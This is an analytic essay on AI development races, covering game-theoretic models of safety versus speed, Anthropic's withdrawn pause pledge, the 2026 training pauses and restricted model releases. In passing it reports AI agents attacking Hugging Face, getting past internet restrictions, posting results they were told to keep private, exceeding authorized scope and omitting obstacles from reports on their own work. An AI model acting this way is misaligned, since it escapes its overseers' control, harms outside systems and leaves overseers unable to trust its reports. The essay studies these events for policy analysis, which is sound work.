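The inequality treated D, the business that a cautious developer loses to its rivals, as a fixed number. In a real race, D depends on how fast the rivals go, which depends on what they expect the cautious developer to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) gives the basic result for AI, which is that the value of arriving first can lead developers to skimp on safety even though this makes a disaster more likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that this model is static, meaning that each developer decides once and can't react to what the others do later.

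*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of catastrophe does not restrain developers, even though they would suffer from it too. In its model the catastrophe is shared, so it cancels out when a developer compares moving first with moving second, and only the fear of coming second remains. Two models from late 2026 contradict this, because in both a developer's own speed changes the chance of a catastrophe.

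### A race between three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to Gan's model, described earlier, of how a developer divides its computing. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

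In Gan's model, every month carries some risk of a catastrophe, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. Part of the risk comes from having a powerful AI and part from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. A developer that goes slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

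One developer wins a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake. Arriving early improves a developer's odds. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three developers' stakes.

Two forces make developers go faster than they would if they decided together. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that a developer that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize. The second, the hazard externality, is that a developer's speed endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but the developer considers only its own.

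Suppose a month's delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by V percent of its current value. A developer that delays alone gets about a third of this benefit. It loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money arrives a month later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. It will wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%. If a common rule slows everyone, the odds of winning don't change and each developer gets the full benefit, so waiting is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25%.

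For N developers, the condition for waiting alone is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total stake. Gan's main scenario sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The table shows the results with both forces, each one alone, and neither. I calculated the 37 months from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

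| Forces at work | V needed to justify a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap in risk between racing and a common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after removing the hazard externality (developers ignoring their rivals' losses). The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that ignores its rivals' losses needs three times the safety benefit to justify any private loss from waiting, including lower odds of winning the prize. Removing either effect also ends this multiplication,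 so whichever is removed first accounts for more of the gap.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% assumption | 25% assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |
| Hazard externality's share, average of both orders | 35% | 56% |

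So if the danger is lower, the competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap on average.

These inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The contest's large role in the main scenario therefore follows partly from this assumption. With a contest half as strong, developers spend only 8% of their computing on capability research and the risk falls to 49%.

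The model can't reproduce the assumed race for some inputs. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers settle on 50%. With the contest held at its original strength, they race at the maximum of 95%. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone then push developers past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. He argues, reasonably, that a full-speed race should be riskier than these general estimates suggest, but a reader who puts the risk at 10% can't use this model to attribute the race to the contest.

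The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race, so it omits much of the cost of delay estimated earlier. The common rule serves only the developers and does not account for the public's losses from a catastrophe or its gains from getting better AI sooner.

### Restraint, audits and open publication

If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the developer cuts only to 10%, its rivals barely react and the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if a rule held everyone to 10%.

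Restraint by one developer is therefore better than nothing in this scenario, but the rivals' response is sensitive to the size of the prize. Gan shows that when a developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large relative to the rest of the stake, and speed up if the prize is small. His main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases. A voluntary pledge by all three developers to go slowly would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

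Gan applies the model to audits that check safety but do not limit speed, as the White House Accord of September 2026 does. If audits pushed every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, they would respond by raising capability research to 75%, leaving none for customers. The risk would still fall to 53.6%. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if speed stayed the same, but only to 66% once developers sped up.

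Gan concludes that such audits won't slow the race, which is right within the model. But the fall from 75% to 53.6% is slightly larger than the one a single developer achieves by almost stopping its capability research. The model also assumes that audits get developers to spend five times as much on safety, and whether any audit would do so is a harder question.

If all developers published every finding about capabilities immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also move all of them forward together, bringing the risk and the payoff closer in the same proportion, so each would face the same trade-off as under a common rule. Gan warns that delayed releases, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken this result, and real open-weight releases are far from full, immediate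 publication.

### When rivals can watch each other

Developers in Gan's model choose a pace once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment after seeing each other's progress, which makes voluntary restraint possible. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

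In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how the danger of racing, summarised as a single hazard rate, compares with two cutoffs. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them.

| Hazard of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
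| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety does. In one example, the hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The leading firm paces while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, though the example's numbers are illustrative.

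Each firm keeps to the slower pace because the other would otherwise start racing again, so each must be able to tell when the other has sped up. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, and rivals can't see those models. If the safe pace is half the top speed and rivals take six months to find out, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Its rival can then respond but can't undo the lead.

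Hidden progress matters most at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. Pacing fails at any lag if racing isn't very dangerous, and it can survive any lag if racing is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could shorten the lag. Pacing would then be possible in more cases but not guaranteed, since joint racing remains stable at every lag.

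Here, unlike in the earlier arithmetic, visibility alone can sometimes make a pause worthwhile while rivals carry on, because a developer that sees a rival cheat can punish it by racing. The claim that expensive practices need a binding rule is therefore too strong for two firms that can watch each other closely and have a lot to lose from a disaster.

### More developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts towards speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments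 can help in some circumstances.

Gan gets a similar result by adding developers that each bring their own computing. With two developers, 11% of computing goes to capability research and the risk is 53%. With three, the research share is 50% and the risk is 75%. With four, the share reaches its maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%. Under a different assumption about how each developer adds to the risk, research shares can fall as developers join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

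### Paying people to race

All of these models assume that developers calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

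Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

| Choices in a round | Payoff to each player |
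|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |

The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

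Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the other two.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players with a greater general appetite for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Their findings about the race itself come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

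The clearest finding is that players matched each other's choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a rival chose Safe, depending on the statistical model. That would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65% to 70%. The analysis planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, found odds only about 1.3 times as high, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pairs in which both players had settled into risky play.

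The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one full model (p = 0.048) and 21% in another (p = 0.113). In simpler models, however, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster.

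The experiment applies to companies only loosely. Players competed for £2, far less than a company has at stake, and no board, regulator or customer was watching. The setback also hit only players who won or tied, so a player who was behind could take risks without penalty unless they caught up. A catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry would also hit companies that trailed their rivals. The players' tendency to match a rival's choices is easier to apply to companies, and it worked in both directions, since players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had. But players saw every choice their rival made, and developers see far less of what their competitors do.

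## Conditional pauses: promised, withdrawn and, in 2026, carried out

In Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, developers choose their speed under pressure from rivals. A developer that pledges a conditional pause tries to make that choice earlier, while the danger is still hypothetical and stopping would not yet put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic made the best-known such pledge in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still stopped some of their training that summer.

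### How the pledge worked

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a set of safeguards for each capability threshold. According to GovAI, if a model was about to reach a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and release until they were.

A conditional pause works only if the developer notices that its model is approaching a threshold before the model crosses it. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and for a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize how often they tested over how well. It also dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size. But a developer that doesn't know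 how close its model is to a threshold may not learn that it should have paused until the model has crossed it.

A footnote to the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the scheme, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists "exportable" as one of three qualities it wants in risk governance. Rivals copied the idea of halting development more readily than they firmly promised to do it. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting development, but SaferAI found no strong commitment to doing so in any of them, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

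### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready. Instead, it separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ a great deal from its own plans for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe, which would mean restricting the developer's own chief executive. Its own plans cover logging, alignment tests, attacks on its safeguards and published reports. It adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

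Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

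Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that pausing alone would backfire, because in the model the other developers slow down when one almost stops. However, Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful, so the model doesn't cover the race Anthropic was worried about, in which the companies that carry on are more reckless than the one that stops.

Another justification, according to GovAI, is that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it, which may mislead the public about the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explained the company's reasoning in a detailed blog post.

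The earlier figures for a lone pause show how strong this incentive could be. A developer that paused alone gained 55 and lost 220, so declaring the threshold crossed would leave it 165 worse off. If its test results were ambiguous and outsiders had a 10% chance of finding out that it should have made the declaration, the penalty for staying silent would have to exceed 1,650, or 30 times the gain from pausing, to make honesty the better choice.

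Dropping the pause removes this incentive, but letting someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed the threshold would also remove it. Anthropic accepts this in principle, writing that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold for models that can copy and maintain themselves into a "checkpoint", which calls only for further tests. Version 3 dropped the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic said that models at the checkpoint level did not need the stricter safeguards after all. That may be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the cost of those safeguards influenced the decision.

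Anthropic keeps part of the pledge in an appendix, where it promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet the second test. In April 2026, the company clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the policy now states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That wording commits Anthropic to very little, but it describes the pauses that followed better than the formal conditions do.

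### A mixed verdict

GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have cost the company money, and it might have pushed governments to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. The analysts doubted that such a report would get the same reaction as a pause.

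The change also reduced trust in Anthropic. Despite the footnote, many people had understood the pledge as binding, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them. Karnofsky described the old promise as an "implied" commitment to pause, but others argue it was stronger than that.

GovAI defends the policy by comparing three options open to Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exit when a pause came due, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer more transparency. GovAI prefers the third option, partly because its analysts had never thought a pause likely.

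This is a good reason to drop a promise that nobody expects the company to honour, but a weaker reason to promise as little as Anthropic did. GovAI itself suggests commitments that would not have depended on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It also points out that a company that blames a collective action problem should be campaigning harder for regulation.

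GovAI feared that rivals would weaken their own promises in turn, but in September OpenAI moved partly in the opposite direction. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety cases before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error. A safety case is a detailed, structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power companies produce similar documents.

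A safety-case requirement like this stops training unless somebody can argue that it is safe, whereas under the 2023 pledge training continued unless a test showed that a model was nearing a threshold. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also rest on arguments instead of fixed lists of controls, so its ideas and OpenAI's have become more alike. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and for now its own staff and board committees decide whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic noted the weakness of this approach in its own policy, which is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

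### The pauses that happened

Most of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or got onto the internet during tests and training. None of the pauses came from a pledge like those made in 2023.

| Began | Developer | What stopped | Trigger | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Varied | OpenAI restored workloads one at a time |
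| July or August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | The same attack, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" for hacking | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same two developments | Not stated | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Early August | OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Varied | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
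| Summer | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Three incidents it disclosed in July | Several weeks for the RL | Most RL had resumed by 1 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions | 11 days | 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Six weeks planned | January 2027, unless extended |

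OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's summer measures. It says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a sum. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing used for the activity being monitored. That is four times the share Amodei gave for Anthropic's misuse filters, although OpenAI's monitoring covers internal work rather than ordinary customers. Unlike the delay from a pause, this use of computing continues after training resumes.

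Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer and briefly stopped its in-house hacking tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company did not disclose any of this until most of the training had restarted.

The broadest pause came in September. OpenAI first halted the training run in which an agent had reached a public chatbot, then paused its other work with its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further attacks on its own defences. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

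OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown software flaws they found. The pause has since ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from the incident, so the pause on everything else was probably somewhat shorter. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

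On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei promised to review the delay in January and extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

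### How far they count against the claim

Two leading developers paused within weeks of each other without any law requiring it, even though pauses are the practice that rivals should be least likely to copy. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that developers don't adopt expensive practices.

It is less of a problem for the claim about spread. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after their own agents had misbehaved. Fortune (2026) found their explanations similar, since both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. A shared technical fault explains the timing at least as well as imitation does. Anthropic stopped its tests after incidents that it had disclosed in July, and OpenAI's account of its own pause came out in August, so Anthropic could hardly have been following OpenAI's published example.

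The pauses whose length is known were also short. For a model that adds $10 billion a year in revenue, as in the earlier example, a two-week delay would defer about $0.38 billion and an 11-day delay about $0.3 billion. These sums would be smaller if the release slipped by less than the length of the pause in training. OpenAI may also have found other uses for its chips. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause of a few weeks that frees scarce chips costs much less than the open-ended stop that Anthropic promised in 2023.

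Each developer decided for itself what to stop, for how long and on what evidence to restart. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside assessor, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Published thresholds did play a part, though. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" level for hacking ability. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached it, applied its strictest security rules and kept Astra work paused wherever it fell short of them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. This is close to what the inventors of conditional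 pauses intended. Because the Hugging Face attack had happened a few weeks earlier, it is hard to say whether the threshold alone would have had the same effect. OpenAI maintained that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence against the claim. In the same example, a six-week delay would defer about $1.15 billion. Amodei called the company's delays costly, and he announced this one 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. He also denied that any incident had prompted it. It is fairer to count the delay as a burdensome practice that a developer adopted voluntarily. The summer's accidents had made caution more popular, and a careful company might expect praise, but explaining every pause that way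 would make the claim impossible to disprove.

The delay doesn't yet show that competition spreads such practices. That would require a rival to postpone its own training in response, at its own expense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published 12 days before Amodei's announcement, already described the company's pauses and held-back models as a way of pacing development. Either company may have influenced the other, or both may have been responding to the same events.

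Written promises were a poor guide to behaviour in 2026. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it then paused several times. An outsider who read only its policy would have expected less restraint than the company showed, whereas studies of decoupling would suggest that companies show less restraint than their policies promise.

### Attempts to slow down together

Both companies' leaders wanted rivals to slow down too. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that at a September staff meeting Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with other developers. Siddiqui adds that agreement might be hard to reach. The same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman publicly agreed with it.

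The US government has so far left the matter to the companies. The White House Accord, which Anthropic and other leading developers signed that September, relies on them to police themselves. In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He called for mandatory tests by government agencies or third parties, risk assessments that cover models used only inside companies, and measures against AI that improves itself without human involvement. These proposals partly answer GovAI's complaint that Anthropic wasn't pressing hard enough for regulation.

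In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi doubts the whole strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. If its best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, their spread doesn't make up for the faster pace. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

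Antitrust law makes joint action harder. A pause of the kind Altman discussed could resemble the agreement to restrict output that Felstead warned about, even if every company sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. Competition law generally treats separate decisions more leniently, and the pauses of 2026 appear to have been separate. Short of a law, a public promise to match careful rivals, like the one in Anthropic's appendix, is probably easier to defend than a private deal, though it takes effect only if those rivals can prove they are careful.

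OpenAI's October restart shows how a voluntary joint pause could go wrong. A rival that had stopped alongside OpenAI and waited for an announcement before resuming would have lost 22 more days than OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other only if each soon notices when the other speeds up, but a real developer can restart training without anyone outside knowing.

Anthropic has promised more detailed proposals. In its October roadmap, the company treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It plans to finish a policy framework on research speed by 15 January 2027 and will decide that month whether to start training its next model.

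## Withholding or restricting capable models

A developer that has already trained a dangerous model can still limit who uses it. It can withhold the model permanently, release it late, release it only to vetted users, or release it to everyone with the riskiest functions blocked. These four choices cost very different amounts. Suppose again that a new model would add $10 billion a year in revenue, with $1 billion of that coming from vetted users and $500 million from the riskiest functions.

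| Choice | Who can use the model | Revenue lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Never release it | The developer's staff | $10 billion |
| Vetted users only | Staff and vetted users | $9 billion |
| Delay it by two months | Staff, then everyone | $1.7 billion |
| Block the riskiest functions | Everyone, without those functions | $0.5 billion |

If selling the blocked functions to vetted specialists then recovers 60% of the lost sales, blocking costs the developer $0.2 billion a year, about the same as delaying the whole model by a week.

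A developer that withholds or restricts a model can still use it internally. When Google limited its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected partners in September 2026, thousands of its own employees were already using it, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. In one project, Argon agents found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. The developer gives up less by withholding a model because it can still use the model for its own work, including building the next one.

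Restricting a model to internal use also leaves some of the danger in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not available to the public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes a second case at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model was instructed to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it.

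### GPT-2 and the rivals that didn't follow

OpenAI had tried a staged release seven years earlier. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

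Anyone could download a model like GPT-2 before OpenAI finished its staged release. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model called CTRL.

OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so delaying the full release cost it little revenue, and the restriction was public. But OpenAI wasn't rewarded for it. The danger was speculative, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A rival that copied the staged release could have expected the same criticism.

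### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Willison (2026) noted that it was a general-purpose model, held back because Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare for its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the companies that got the model first so that they could look for flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

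On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, relying on broad filters, and Mythos 5 to vetted users. Either the safeguards were much closer to ready than the announcement implied, or Anthropic decided to accept blunt ones that would annoy many users.

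Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public, but OpenAI had used filters from the start to hold back only some of what its model could do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and gave vetted security staff a version that refused less. On 7 May, it added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the three levels differ. When a user asks for a program that exploits a known flaw, the public version refuses, the version for vetted staff writes the program, and GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be better at hacking.

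The practice also extended to biology. R&D World (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to vetted users because of biosecurity concerns.

Google followed in July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. Google limited access to governments and trusted partners to give defenders a "head start" and reduce misuse (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September, Google set up its own vetted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, and used it for the first release of Argon.

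| Model | Who got it first | Stated reason | How long the limit lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Time to fix flaws before attackers find them | 9 weeks | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted users |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Risk of misuse | No end date | Nothing, since the filtered GPT-5.5 was already public |
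| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Head start for defenders, risk of misuse | No end date | Wider vetted access through Fairwind |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Risk of sophisticated cyberattacks | 1 day for the first paying subscribers | A public version that refuses advanced hacking tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | Exceeding its instructions, poor reports of its own work | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later |
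| Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted testers and defenders | More confidence in the model, head start for defenders | 13 days | Access for developers and paying users |

The first organisations got access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans began to get it the next day, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). The limit on the model's hacking ability lasted much longer than that delay. The public version refuses to write working exploits, according to the Bulgarian press report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (Standart). OpenAI planned to loosen restrictions for vetted specialists over time through its Daybreak programme.

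OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was worried about the model's behavior, not about dangerous customers, so vetting users wouldn't have fixed the problem.

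OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In OpenAI's tests, the model omitted obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have been a big improvement on the shelved one, but OpenAI alone decided how much improvement was enough to release it.

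Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

By the end of the year, three of the largest developers were restricting hacking ability, even though restricted release had looked too commercially damaging to spread. But the damaging form, a long delay to an entire model's release, did not continue. Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, whereas later limits on entire models lasted two weeks or less for the models that reached customers. R&D World cites one tracker's estimate that a leading developer released a new frontier model every 49 days in 2026, compared with about every 170 days in 2023. At the 2026 pace, a nine-week delay is longer than a full product cycle.

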